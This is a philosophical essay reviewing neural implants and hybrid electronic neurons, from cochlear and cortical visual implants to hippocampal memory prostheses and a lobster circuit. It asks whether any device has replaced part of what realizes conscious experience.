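Arousal doesn't fit the definition of a background condition very well. The brain needs oxygen to work at all, but it keeps working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when there is often no experience. Wilson's rough test for background conditions gives the same result, since we expect scientists who study consciousness to improve our account of arousal systems. Chalmers says a brain area might play only an enabling role, as the heart does. That could be true of an arousal system in the sense that it doesn't determine what someone experiences, but its effect on the brain's activity is much more specific than that of the heart, which keeps the whole brain alive.

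A third possibility is that the arousal system is an upstream cause. Perhaps having an experience requires the cortex to be in a particular waking state, and the brainstem and thalamus keep it in that state. The total realizer would then include the waking state of the cortex but not the activity that maintains it.

The arousal centres in the brainstem seem most likely to support consciousness mainly by changing how neurons in the thalamus and cortex behave. The monkey experiment suggests that stimulating the thalamus can have some of the same effects. It doesn't cleanly test whether this stimulation can bypass the brainstem, because nobody showed that the monkeys' brainstems were inactive.

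The central thalamus is harder to classify. Chalmers lists several theories that give the thalamus a larger role. Joseph Bogen proposed that an NCC is located in the intralaminar nuclei, which include the central lateral nucleus. Gerald Edelman proposed loops of activity between the thalamus and the cortex. The thalamic part of such a loop belongs to an experience's total realizer if the experience consists in the loop, but not if the thalamus only keeps the cortex active.

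According to *Selective activation of central thalamic fiber pathway facilitates behavioral performance*, people with damage to the central thalamus have lasting problems with attention, working memory and motivation. People with these problems are conscious, so consciousness can survive at least some damage to the region. But the undamaged part may still do whatever consciousness requires. A better experiment, which no one can do yet, would be to silence the central thalamus completely, keep the cortex in its normal waking activity by some other method, and test whether the person was still conscious.

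We can't tell from the success of thalamic stimulation whether the thalamus is part of the realizer of consciousness or only a cause. Liu and colleagues also review trials that stimulated the spinal cord in the neck. Across the two methods, 63 to 74% of minimally conscious patients responded, compared with 26 to 30% of those in a vegetative state. If a good response showed that the stimulated tissue was part of the realizer, the spinal cord would be part of it too, which is very hard to believe.

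Even if the central thalamus belongs to the total realizer, it probably isn't part of the core, because general arousal doesn't determine whether an experience is of hearing a tone or seeing red. But if it does belong to the total realizer, and experiences are total realizers, a device that replaced it would supply part of every experience the patient had.

### What the thalamic stimulator does

The stimulators in these trials passed a current through living tissue in the central thalamus rather than replacing it, and the patients' own neurons responded. Schiff and colleagues chose a patient whose language network had survived, and the higher response rate among minimally conscious patients also makes sense if stimulation depends on surviving networks.

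At most, the stimulator made up for some of the excitation that the thalamus had lost from its damaged inputs. It did not replace those inputs. Schiff and colleagues describe it as approximating the normal role of inputs from the frontal cortex and brainstem, but in a healthy brain these inputs adjust the activity of the thalamus to suit what the person is doing. The stimulator in the 2007 study delivered 100 pulses a second, whatever the patient was doing. In the later trial it was on by day and off by night. It received no information about how alert the person needed to be, so it fails the condition that a replacement must take in what the lost tissue would have taken in.

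The stimulator therefore drives tissue that may be part of the total realizer. In this respect it gets closer to the realizer than a cochlear or retinal implant does, although, unlike them, it replaces no cells. It shows that electronics can affect the level of activity in a living brain, but not that they can do what the thalamus does when someone is conscious.

The table gives confidence levels for the claim that the electronics have not replaced any part of a realizer, on the assumption that experience is realized in the brain.

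| Device | Stage replaced | Stage driven | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Hair cells | Auditory nerve | Replaced an upstream cause; high confidence |
| PRIMA retinal implant | Photoreceptors in the damaged area | Bipolar cells | Replaced an upstream cause; high confidence |
| Auditory brainstem implant | Inner ear and auditory nerve, taken together | Cochlear nucleus | Replaced upstream causes; high confidence, though the status of the cochlear nucleus is less certain |
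| Auditory midbrain implant | Inner ear; auditory nerve and lower brainstem stages bypassed | Inferior colliculus | Replaced no part of a realizer; fairly high confidence |
| Visual-thalamus stimulation (mostly in animals) | None so far; retina bypassed | Lateral geniculate nucleus | Replaced no part of a realizer; high confidence, but the nucleus itself might be part of one |
| Central thalamic stimulator | None | Central thalamus | Replaced no part of a realizer; very high confidence, but whether it drives part of one is open |

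## Implants in the cortex

Implants in the ear, eye and brainstem act on tissue that most likely only causes experience, but we can't be as sure that this is true of the cortex. If seeing something move consists in signals passing between MT/V5 and V1, then electrodes in V1 put current directly into a core realizer, though a device can do this without replacing any part of the realizer.

In a cortical visual implant, a camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, a processor turns the image into a pattern of pulses, and electrodes deliver the pulses to the visual cortex. The device is a crude replacement for the eye, the optic nerve and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which normally send the cortex a signal about the scene. It does not replace the cortical neurons it stimulates, and the patient sees nothing unless they respond.

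### A visual implant and a touch implant

*Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes how, in 1968, Brindley and Lewin implanted electrodes over the right side of a blind woman's visual cortex and made her see light in the left half of her visual field. Dobelle and colleagues later found that such phosphenes appeared as soon as the current started and vanished as soon as it stopped.

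Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, used electrodes that penetrate the cortex rather than rest on its surface. They implanted the array for six months in a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years because of optic nerve damage. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, it was next to the border between V1 and V2, the neighbouring visual area, and 88 of its 96 electrodes produced phosphenes. A single electrode needed about 67 microamps on average to produce one, less than a tenth of what surface electrodes need. When the researchers stimulated several electrodes together, the woman could recognize some letters, including I, L, C, V and O.

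The array could also record from nearby neurons, which makes the study unusually informative about what the tissue contributes. *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses* (Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of trials with one electrode. In the early trials, stimulation raised neural activity slightly and the woman saw nothing. In later trials it raised activity more, and she saw a phosphene. Her experience went with the response of her neurons, not just with whether current was flowing, as we would expect of a device that drives the cortex. However, only about a third of the electrodes picked up neural activity in a typical session.

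The pattern of stimulation also did not reliably predict what she saw. Neighbouring points in V1 normally correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so a row of electrodes should produce a row of phosphenes, but hers were scattered. She recognized some patterns on the first attempt, while others that should have looked like letters were unrecognizable. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest several explanations. The current may excite fibres that are only passing through the area, or activate groups of neurons that have opposing effects. Blind people also have trouble reporting exactly where a phosphene is, because they can't see a point to fix their eyes on.

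Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, built a computer model based on the known organization of V1. It predicted the location, size, brightness and shape of phosphenes that people had reported in many earlier studies. They expect that organization to limit how well patients see with cortical implants for the foreseeable future. The model's success suggests that an implant's effects depend heavily on how V1 responds to the current.

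Touch implants work in much the same way. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021 on a man with paralysed arms and legs who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Sensors in the robotic hand triggered pulses in the part of his touch cortex that normally responds to his hand, and he felt the contact as coming from his own hand. In a standard test of picking up and moving objects, his median time fell from 20.9 seconds without this stimulation to 10.2 seconds with it.

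His reports are better evidence that he felt something than the shorter time is, since people can use signals they don't consciously notice. The electronics had taken over from the skin, the nerves of the arm, the spinal cord and the touch pathway through the brainstem and thalamus, but his touch cortex still had to turn the pulses into whatever activity is needed to feel a touch.

### How far visual implants have come

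All cortical visual implants are still experimental. *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (Koff, 2026) describes six years of results from Orion, an implant with 60 electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Six people joined the study in 2018 and 2019. Surgeons removed three of the devices after three years, but fewer than 4% of electrodes failed. One participant had a seizure early in the study. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that Orion's users could find objects about the size of a fist and detect a moving bar, but that this is far from natural vision.

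Another system uses many small wireless stimulators instead of a single array. Ophthalmology Times' *Intracortical visual prosthesis* (2026) reported in May that a third person had received the system, with 34 stimulators and 544 electrodes in total, and that the trial was looking for more volunteers.

Neuralink's device, Blindsight, has had far more publicity. Elon Musk, the company's founder, announced that the first implant was coming "soon", but Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) found that the company had reported no human implantation as of November 2026. In 2024, Blindsight received the American regulator's "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't approve a device for use. The most concrete result so far comes from a monkey that looked towards an artificial stimulus in at least two-thirds of trials,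 according to Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos*.

Musk says Blindsight could help people who have lost both eyes and the optic nerves, if their visual cortex is intact. *Advances in neuroprostheses* likewise excludes blindness caused by cortical damage from the conditions that cortical implants could treat. The existing devices are for people who still have V1, not for those who have lost it and would need an implant to replace it.

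### The case against V1

Even a device that only stimulates V1 acts more directly on experience if V1 is part of a core realizer than if V1 merely supplies input to one. Neuroscientists have disagreed since the 1990s about which role V1 plays.

Binocular rivalry seems to be evidence against V1 as the NCC for what we see. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey horizontal stripes in one eye and vertical stripes in the other, and the monkey reports seeing horizontal ones. According to Chalmers, many V1 cells that prefer vertical stripes still fire. Most V1 cells fire according to what reaches the eyes, unlike those in the inferior temporal cortex. He concludes that V1 is unlikely to be or contain the NCC, but allows that a small group of its cells might be the NCC, or that V1 might matter for some aspects of vision and not others.

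Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that the NCC of vision lies outside V1. They thought the neurons of the NCC would have to send signals directly to the front of the brain, which V1 does not appear to do. They also cited cases in which V1 carries information that is missing from experience. When two colours of equal brightness alternate quickly enough, people see a single fused colour, but colour-sensitive cells in V1 still respond to the alternation. In another experiment, people could no longer see which way a set of stripes was tilted, although V1 cells still carried that information.

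Kozuch and Kriegel, in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, turn this kind of evidence into a general method. They assume that the neural basis of an experience must represent what the experience represents. A match is then weak evidence that an area is the basis, because some other area might match too, but a mismatch rules the area out. Their example is an experiment by Semir Zeki, who recorded from V1 while monkeys looked at a patchwork of coloured rectangles. Under red light, a tan rectangle still looks tan to us, and presumably to monkeys. But V1 cells that prefer red light fired more when the rectangle reflected more red light. Kozuch and Kriegel conclude that, if the experiment does reveal a mismatch, V1 isn't the basis of colour experience. Zeki noted that other cells in V1 might follow the colours we see.

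These mismatches are good evidence that V1 alone doesn't realize what we see. They are weaker evidence that V1 isn't part of the realizer, because a part need not match the whole. If an experience of motion consists in an exchange between V1 and MT/V5, we should expect V1's firing alone to differ from the experience in some respects. Brain scans of people in binocular rivalry also make the monkey recordings harder to interpret, because they show V1 activity rising and falling with what the person sees, though those changes could reflect signals from later areas.

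### The case for V1

According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first wave of activity through the visual cortex is unconscious, and experience begins only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This would explain why a delayed pulse to V1 made moving phosphenes look mostly stationary in Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment.

Block also cites an experiment in which Super, Lamme and colleagues recorded from V1 in monkeys. Some trials showed a figure against a textured background, and the monkeys got a reward for looking towards the figure. In other trials there was no figure, and they had to keep their eyes still. When a monkey detected the figure, V1 cells responded more strongly to it than to the background. This extra response is probably due to feedback. It disappears under anaesthesia, although V1 cells in an anaesthetized animal still distinguish orientations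 and directions of movement.

When the researchers made the figure fainter or increased the share of trials without a figure, the extra response became equally strong, on average, whether or not the monkey looked at the figure. So the extra response can't simply reflect the monkey's decision to look. Block thinks it may indicate an experience of the figure, or even be part of what realizes that experience.

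So the two sides may be drawing conclusions from different activity in the same area. The firing that continues for unseen stripes could be part of the first wave, which almost everyone would call input, while the feedback response could be part of the realizer. But feedback to V1 could also be a consequence of an experience realized elsewhere, in which case it would also disappear under anaesthesia. The pulse experiment makes this less likely, since disrupting a consequence shouldn't change what people see. It can't rule out that V1 only sustains the activity in MT/V5, though.

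### Flashes without V1

People with damage to V1 offer a more direct test. In 2000, Alan Cowey and Vincent Walsh reported on GY, a man who had lost almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere in childhood. He saw moving phosphenes when they applied magnetic pulses to MT/V5 on the undamaged side, but not when they did so on the damaged side. They also stimulated the visual cortex of a man who was blind because of damage outside the cortex, and he did see phosphenes. The recurrent view predicts these results, because MT/V5 on GY's damaged side had almost no V1 to exchange signals with.

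Later reports fit the view less well. In 2007 Juha Silvanto and colleagues stimulated MT/V5 on both sides of GY's brain in close succession, and GY reported phosphenes that extended into the blind half of his visual field. In 2014 Chiara Mazzi and colleagues found that two patients who had lost V1 on one side saw phosphenes after pulses to the parietal cortex on that side.

All three patients still had V1 in the other hemisphere, and the hemispheres are connected, so the remaining V1 may have taken part. Their brains had also had time to reorganize. A better test would involve someone who had normal sight and then lost V1 on both sides. The reports suggest that a person can see a simple flash without V1 on the corresponding side of the brain, which makes it doubtful that every visual experience needs a loop through that part of V1. They don't show that V1 contributes nothing to ordinary seeing.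 V1 may well be part of the core realizer of some visual experiences, but no experiment has settled this.

### What a V1 implant does

If V1 only supplies input, an implant there resembles an auditory brainstem implant. The V1 implant replaces the eye and the pathway to the cortex, but it still stimulates an upstream cause of the experience. The experience would occur in later areas, which the implant doesn't stimulate directly.

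If V1 belongs to the core realizer, the implant drives part of that realizer but doesn't replace it. On the recurrent view, V1 has to send signals forward, receive signals back and respond to them. The implant does none of this, since it gets its input from a camera and has no connection through which MT/V5 could influence it. The patient's V1 neurons still do all of it, just as they would if the signal had come from the eye.

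The phosphene vanishes when the current stops, which shows that the current sustains the experience, as light sustains ordinary seeing. It does not show that the current is part of what realizes the experience.

The answer to the dispute over V1 greatly affects how close the electronics come to the realizer, but not whether they have replaced any of it. We can therefore be more confident that they haven't replaced any of the realizer than we can be about V1.

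### Replaying a whole brain

Today's implants stimulate a small patch of cortex, and the neurons still influence one another. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine a device that would keep all the tissue but replace every cause of every neuron's firing, so the neurons would no longer influence one another.

Their thought experiment starts with a participant who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Meanwhile, the researchers record every action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron produces when it fires, from every neuron in her brain. They then go through three steps:

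1. They play the recording back into the same neurons with a voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron's voltage at whatever value the experimenter chooses. Each neuron fires exactly when it did before, but the clamp makes it fire and overrides any influence from other neurons.
2. They use light to block every synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another. The clamps keep the firing the same.
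3. They cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive, and replay the recording in both the removed tissue and the rest of the brain.

At each step, we have to judge whether the participant still sees green. We can't judge this from her behaviour. The replay also activates the neurons that control her hand, so she presses the button whatever she experiences.

Philosophers have more often imagined replacing the neurons while preserving the causal relations between the parts, as in the chip-replacement case that Zenon Pylyshyn described and Chalmers later used. In the replay, at least until the surgery, the neurons remain but no longer affect one another. If a realizer needs both living tissue and internal causal links, neither case preserves it.

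The possible answers have different implications for what a realizer must include:

| Does she still see green? | What the realizer needs | Does it need internal causal links? |
|---|---|---|
| No, from step 1 onward | Neurons that make one another fire | Yes |
| Yes in step 1, no from step 2 | The right firing and working synapses | Only the effects of synapses within cells |
| Yes in steps 1 and 2, no in step 3 | The right firing in the right spatial arrangement | No |
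| Yes in all three | The right firing | No |

Gidon and colleagues think that many neuroscientists should say yes throughout. If experience depends on certain neurons firing, and other neurons matter only because they cause that firing, then it shouldn't matter if something else causes the firing instead. They apply this reasoning even to recurrent processing. If feedback matters only for the action potentials it produces in V1, the clamp can produce them instead.

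But if removing the visual cortex makes no difference, removing more tissue shouldn't either. The researchers could keep cutting until each neuron was in a separate dish, and the participant would still see green. Gidon and colleagues intend this as a reason to doubt that firing alone is enough. It is a strong reason, because only the timing of the recording would then connect the neurons, and it is hard to say why they should make up one person's experience.

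Someone who thinks that experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field can stop at step 3, because moving the tissue changes the field. There is also a reason to stop at step 2. The clamps control the cell bodies, but in step 1 signals still cross the synapses and affect the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Blocking the synapses in step 2 stops this, so the two steps differ in what happens inside the neurons, even though the action potentials are the same. Gidon and colleagues reply that one could record and replay these other processes too.

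### Do realizers need internal causal links?

Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how a system's parts can affect one another, implies that the participant loses consciousness in step 1. The problem with this answer is that the participant then has an experience on one occasion but not on another, even though the same neurons fire in exactly the same way. Gidon and colleagues argue that if they recorded the activity of every cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would still pump blood, and they ask why an experience should be different.

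The comparison assumes that firing produces experience, as a heart's contractions move blood. Experience may instead be more like a conversation. Two actors who repeat a recorded conversation word for word make the same sounds, but neither is answering the other. If experience is like that, the causal links are part of the experience as well as a way to produce the right pattern.

Functionalists have a particular reason to give this answer. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, and during the replay no brain state has its usual effects on other brain states. Gidon and colleagues say that functionalist theories don't necessarily conflict with consciousness in step 1. They mention global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems, and point out that the replay reproduces the pattern of broadcasting. But a broadcast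 has to affect the systems that receive it, and in the replay the clamps determine what the receiving neurons do, whatever the other neurons send.

A follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), accepts that functionalists should regard the replay as changing the experience, and bases an objection to functionalism on this. It describes a computer simulation of five cortical neurons with two inputs. Green light activates both inputs and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one input, and one neuron fires. In one version of the replay, the clamp compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if the two differ. When the simulated subject sees red during a replay of green, the clamp supplies the missing input. When the subject sees green, the voltages match, so the clamp injects nothing.

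In that last case the neurons behave exactly as they would without the clamp. But with the clamp in place they could not have behaved differently, because it would have forced the green pattern on them even if the light had been red. If a computation depends partly on what the system would have done with other inputs, the clamp has changed the computation without changing what the neurons actually did. A functionalist who identifies experience with computation then seems to have to say that the clamp changed the experience too.

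This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a realizer must include unused alternatives, but less serious for someone who thinks it needs actual causal links. John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see, and gladly stays. He couldn't have left, but the lock isn't why he stayed. Similarly, when the clamp injects no current, the neurons still make one another fire. One can therefore say that the subject's experience is unchanged in this case but would be lost in a full replay, where the clamps cause all the firing. That seems the most plausible verdict, although it rests on judgements about cases and no experiment supports it.

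Gidon and colleagues think visual implants might eventually provide some evidence about whether experience requires neurons to affect one another. If it does, an implant that controls too much of the cortex should start to reduce what the patient sees, and adding electrodes beyond that point could make vision worse.

Such a result would be hard to interpret, because larger arrays could also make vision worse by sending the cortex a confused signal. A perfect implant would be no more informative. Suppose it made every neuron in V1 fire exactly as it had when the patient saw something move, while the rest of her brain started in the same state as before and was free to respond. The other areas would receive the same signals from V1, so she would say that she saw motion, even if seeing motion consists in a loop between V1 and those areas and the implant had broken it by stopping V1 from responding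 to feedback.

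## Devices that compute in place of central brain tissue

Visual and touch implants get their signals from sensors outside the brain, but a few experimental devices record from one group of neurons in the brain, compute something from the recording, and stimulate another group. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* calls such a device a cortical prosthesis and contrasts it with sensory and motor prostheses, which connect the brain to something outside it. If electronics have ever replaced part of a realizer, they most likely did so between two parts of a nervous system.

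To count as replacing a core realizer, a device would have to meet three conditions:

- The original tissue is gone or silent. If it is still active, the experience may still consist in what it does.
- The device does the tissue's work in both directions. It responds to signals from neighbouring areas and sends them signals that depend on what it received, as a loop like the one between V1 and MT/V5 would require.
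- The experience depended on that tissue as part of its core realizer, and not just as hearing depends on hair cells.

The patient would also have to go on having the experience with the device in place.

### Predicting one part of the hippocampus from another

In the hippocampus, signals pass from region CA3 to the neighbouring region CA1, which sends its output to other parts of the brain. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson, Dong Song and their colleagues have worked for many years on a device that records from CA3, predicts the activity CA1 should produce, and stimulates CA1 to produce it.

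*Memory Prosthesis* describes the parts of the model. For each CA1 neuron, it adds up three quantities:

w = u + a + ε

Here u is the effect of recent spikes in CA3, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own last spikes, and ε is random noise. When w reaches a threshold, the model predicts a spike. The term u is hard to calculate because two CA3 spikes close together can have more or less effect than the same two spikes far apart. The model handles this with Volterra kernels, functions that give the effect of a spike, or a combination of spikes, according to how long ago each spike occurred.

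The researchers fit these functions to recordings from both regions, so they don't need to know how the cells in between produce the result. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity in eight people with epilepsy.

An experiment in rats came closest to replacing brain tissue with a device. Researchers trained the rats on a memory task, then used a drug to disrupt the connections from CA3 to CA1. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the rats succeeded on fewer than 50% of trials without the device and more than 90% with it.

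The device replaced the connection between the two regions, but the CA1 neurons were still alive. Although the model computes what CA1's output should be, the electrodes are in CA1, so living cells have to produce that output and pass it on. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* sets a higher standard for a true memory prosthesis, which would have to replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass the damage, because stimulation may stop working as disease destroys more of the network.

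The human trials enrolled people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so doctors could find where their seizures began. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulation computed by the model in real time improved such patients' memory for pictures by about 35%.

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested a simpler method in 14 patients. They recorded from each patient's hippocampus while the patient looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. From these recordings they derived a four-second pattern of pulses for each category, leaving out whatever the categories had in common. They then stimulated the patient's hippocampus with the pattern for "animal", for example, as a new picture of an animal appeared, and later tested whether the patient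 recognized the picture.

Stimulation significantly changed memory in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered losses by almost two to one. Among patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was 37.9%, and improvements outnumbered losses by more than four to one. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns weren't very accurate and would have to improve before the benefit was consistent.

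These devices assisted the hippocampus rather than replacing it. Researchers silenced no tissue in the patients, half of whom already had intact memory. A fixed pattern also receives no input from the brain while it plays, so it can't perform CA1's function, which requires responding to CA3. The results in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* fit this reading. Patterns derived from one rat improved the memory of other rats that were new to the task's longer delays. The paper explains that the patterns induced the kind of encoding the task required, which a working hippocampus then had to carry out.

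It is also unclear whether any experience consists in what CA1 does. People can lose the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and still perceive the world around them. But the hippocampus could help to realize the experience of remembering. It could equally be a cause of that experience, if it retrieves the memory and the recollection takes place in the cortex. The trials don't help us decide between these possibilities, because they measured whether patients picked the right picture, not what remembering it was like. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes memory devices in general as "still largely exploratory".

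### A chip that learned to blink

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps animals learn well-timed movements. If a rat repeatedly hears a sound just before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the sound. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, gave this job to a silicon chip in three anaesthetized rats. The chip worked like this:

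1. Electrodes recorded from the pontine nuclei, which normally carry the sound signal to the cerebellum, and from the inferior olive, which carries the signal of the puff. (In one rat they used an earlier station for the puff.)
2. When the chip detected the sound, it started a signal that gradually fell. The strength of a single artificial synapse set its starting level.
3. When the signal dropped below a threshold, the chip stimulated the motor pathway to the face, and the rat blinked.
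4. If a puff arrived while the sound was on, the chip weakened the synapse. On the next trial the signal started lower and reached the threshold sooner. If the sound came alone, the chip strengthened the synapse again.

This is a simplified version of what many neuroscientists think the cerebellum does. The puff weakens the connections that carry the sound signal to certain cells. Those cells then stop firing earlier, which releases the blink.

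The rat with the best results first blinked on the 53rd trial. By the last third of training, it blinked on 45% of trials, about 313 milliseconds after the sound began. The puff was due at 300 milliseconds, and an intact rat starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before it. Another rat blinked on only 22.5% of trials, because the chip detected the sound on only 40% of trials and the puff on 29%. When the puffs stopped, two of the rats stopped blinking at the sound, as an intact rat eventually would. The third still blinked occasionally, because the chip falsely detected puffs.

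Unlike the hippocampal model, the chip learned something new. Hogri and colleagues compare the two kinds of device to two kinds of amnesia. A model fitted to old recordings can retain what the animal had already learned but can't learn anything else, while their chip can learn but retains nothing the animal had learned before.

Hogri and colleagues didn't remove the cerebellum. They relied on deep anaesthesia, under which rats don't make learned blinks, and none of the rats blinked unless the chip triggered it. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, tested a related device and also treated the anaesthetic as having inactivated the circuit. That assumption is reasonable for this one reflex, but it doesn't show that the whole cerebellum was silent. Hogri and colleagues say that the next step should be tests in awake animals with cerebellar damage.

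The chip received and sent signals, but it lacked the cerebellum's connection back to the inferior olive. Once a real cerebellum has learned to blink in time, it sends a signal through this connection that blocks the signal about the puff. The chip's stimulation happened to have the same effect, because it caused so much electrical interference that the chip couldn't detect the puff for 150 milliseconds.

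The rats were unconscious, so presumably they had no experience to replace. The reflex also doesn't seem to need the parts of the brain that most theories of consciousness focus on. *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* notes that animals without a telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cerebral cortex, can still learn the blink, while animals without a cerebellum can't. People born without a cerebellum often move and speak clumsily, but they are plainly conscious. An excellent artificial cerebellum would therefore replace central brain tissue but provide little evidence about whether silicon can realize an experience.

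### A bridge across damaged cortex

Guggenmos, Azin and colleagues (2013), in *Restoration of function after brain damage using a neural prosthesis*, connected two areas of the cortex in rats after an injury to a third. They trained the rats to reach through a narrow slot for a food pellet, then damaged the main motor area for the forelimb. The premotor area in front of it could still send signals to the spinal cord but had lost its link with the area that handles touch. The researchers fixed a small battery-powered device to the skull to restore that link. According to an account published by CDMRP (2014), an American military programme, whenever the device detected a movement signal in the premotor area, it waited about as long as the damaged area would have taken, then sent a pulse to the touch area.

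Rats with the device did better by the third day after the injury and were reaching almost normally by the 15th. Untreated rats didn't recover. In a third group, the device sent pulses at random times, regardless of activity in the premotor area, at about the same average rate. These rats performed about half as well as the first group. So the timing of the pulses mattered, but some of the benefit came from stimulation alone.

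The bridge computes very little. It detects a spike, waits and sends a pulse, in one direction only. The lost motor area did far more, since it had its own connections to the spinal cord and helped control the movement. By the definitions used for other implants, the bridge bypasses the motor area and drives the touch area.

The surviving tissue may also take over more of the device's function over time. *The impact of closed-loop intracortical stimulation on neural activity in brain-injured, anesthetized animals* found that this kind of stimulation raised firing rates and made neurons fire more in bursts. Sanders mentions in *Brain chip enables injured rats to control movements* that a rat might need the bridge only temporarily if the bridge makes new connections grow. Living tissue would then be the lasting replacement for the lost link.

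The damaged area probably wasn't what realized the rats' feeling of touch. *Post-Ischemic Reorganization of Sensory Responses in Cerebral Cortex* reports recordings from rats four weeks after a similar injury, in which both the touch area and the premotor area still responded clearly to touches on the paw. So the rats still had the native tissue most likely to realize whatever they felt when they gripped a pellet. Also, the test measured how well they grasped, which can improve without any change in what they felt.

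### Electronic neurons in living circuits

The clearest case of electronics replacing neurons comes from the stomach of the California spiny lobster, where a circuit of 14 neurons controls the muscles that move food along. In *Physics and Medicine*, Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) describe deliberately damaging a key neuron, after which the others fired so irregularly that the muscles couldn't have used their signals. They then connected an electronic neuron in its place, and the normal rhythm returned. The parts cost $7.50, according to UCSD (1999), the university where they worked.

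The electronic neuron could be so cheap because its makers ignored most of what goes on inside a cell. They had found that three or four variables were enough to describe how a lobster neuron's voltage changes. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the equations, which in the three-variable version are:

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

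dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the neuron's voltage, y is a fast current, z is a slow one, I is current from outside, and the other letters are constants. The constant μ is very small, so z changes slowly. While the neuron fires, z builds up and pulls the voltage down until the burst of spikes ends. Then z falls and another burst can begin. The circuit solves these equations continuously using ordinary analogue components. In the simplest kind of connection, the current between two neurons depends on the difference between their voltages, so each constantly affects the other.

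In the early 1990s, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues connected computer-simulated neurons to a living network, as they report in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*. UCSD therefore exaggerated when it called the later lobster experiment the first time that artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network. But the lobster experiment did restore a function that the circuit had lost, and its team next planned to replace the remaining neurons one at a time, the procedure that Chalmers imagines for a whole brain.

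The lobster neuron was not working, and its substitute exchanged signals with its neighbours in both directions. But there is no reason to think that an experience depended on that neuron. Whether or not lobsters feel anything, the circuit times the movements of a stomach. The same kind of circuit from a crab keeps working after researchers remove it from the animal. In *RTHybrid*, for instance, researchers pinned the cluster of neurons in a dish and connected one of them to a software neuron.

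Other hybrid circuits use tissue from parts of the brain that matter more to perception. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes how Gwendal Le Masson and colleagues connected living neurons from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual part of the thalamus, to artificial neurons that replaced others in the circuit. By adjusting the feedback inhibition of the living cells, they could cut off sensory signals to the cortex, much as happens in sleep. *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator* describes an electronic neuron in a closed loop with cells in a slice of mouse hippocampus. Both experiments used tissue outside the body, so no animal saw or remembered anything through the circuits.

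Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to copy individual mammalian neurons much more closely. They recorded from rat neurons in the hippocampus and in the circuit that controls breathing, then looked for settings that would make their silicon design behave the same way. Across 60 patterns of input current, the predicted and recorded voltages showed 94 to 97% agreement.

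The timing of spikes matched much less well. For the hippocampal neuron, the score was 29% in one test and 43% in another, where 100% would mean that every spike coincided. Because spikes are brief, a circuit can have nearly the right voltage most of the time and still fire at the wrong moments. Neurons affect one another largely through their spikes, so this falls well short of the perfect duplicate of a neuron's input and output that Chalmers's argument requires. The chip was also compared only with recordings, and didn't take the place of a neuron in a working hippocampus. The Transmitter's *artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* reports that the researchers were using the chip to adjust breathing and heart rhythms in live rats and sheep.

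### How close any of them comes

None of these devices meets all three conditions.

| Device | Is the tissue gone or silent? | Does it work in both directions? | Did an experience depend on the tissue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal model in rats | A drug disrupted the connection; CA1 was alive | No, CA3 to CA1 only | Possibly, but untested |
| Fixed hippocampal patterns in patients | No | No, it played a set pattern | Possibly, but untested |
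| Cerebellar chip | Anaesthetized, not removed | Partly | Almost certainly not |
| Cortical bridge | Yes, damaged | No, premotor to touch area only | Probably not |
| Electronic lobster neuron | Yes | Yes | No reason to think so |

The pattern in the table arises because engineers can replace a circuit completely when it is small and they know what it does, and such circuits tend to run stomachs and reflexes. For complicated tissue such as the hippocampus, they can fit a model to recordings without understanding how the tissue works. But Hogri and colleagues point out that the recordings have to come from tissue that still works. By the time a patient needs a replacement, it is usually too late to make them, and few people would have electrodes put in a healthy brain in case of a future stroke.

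A replacement for part of the visual cortex would face this problem as well as the dispute over which areas realize visual experience.

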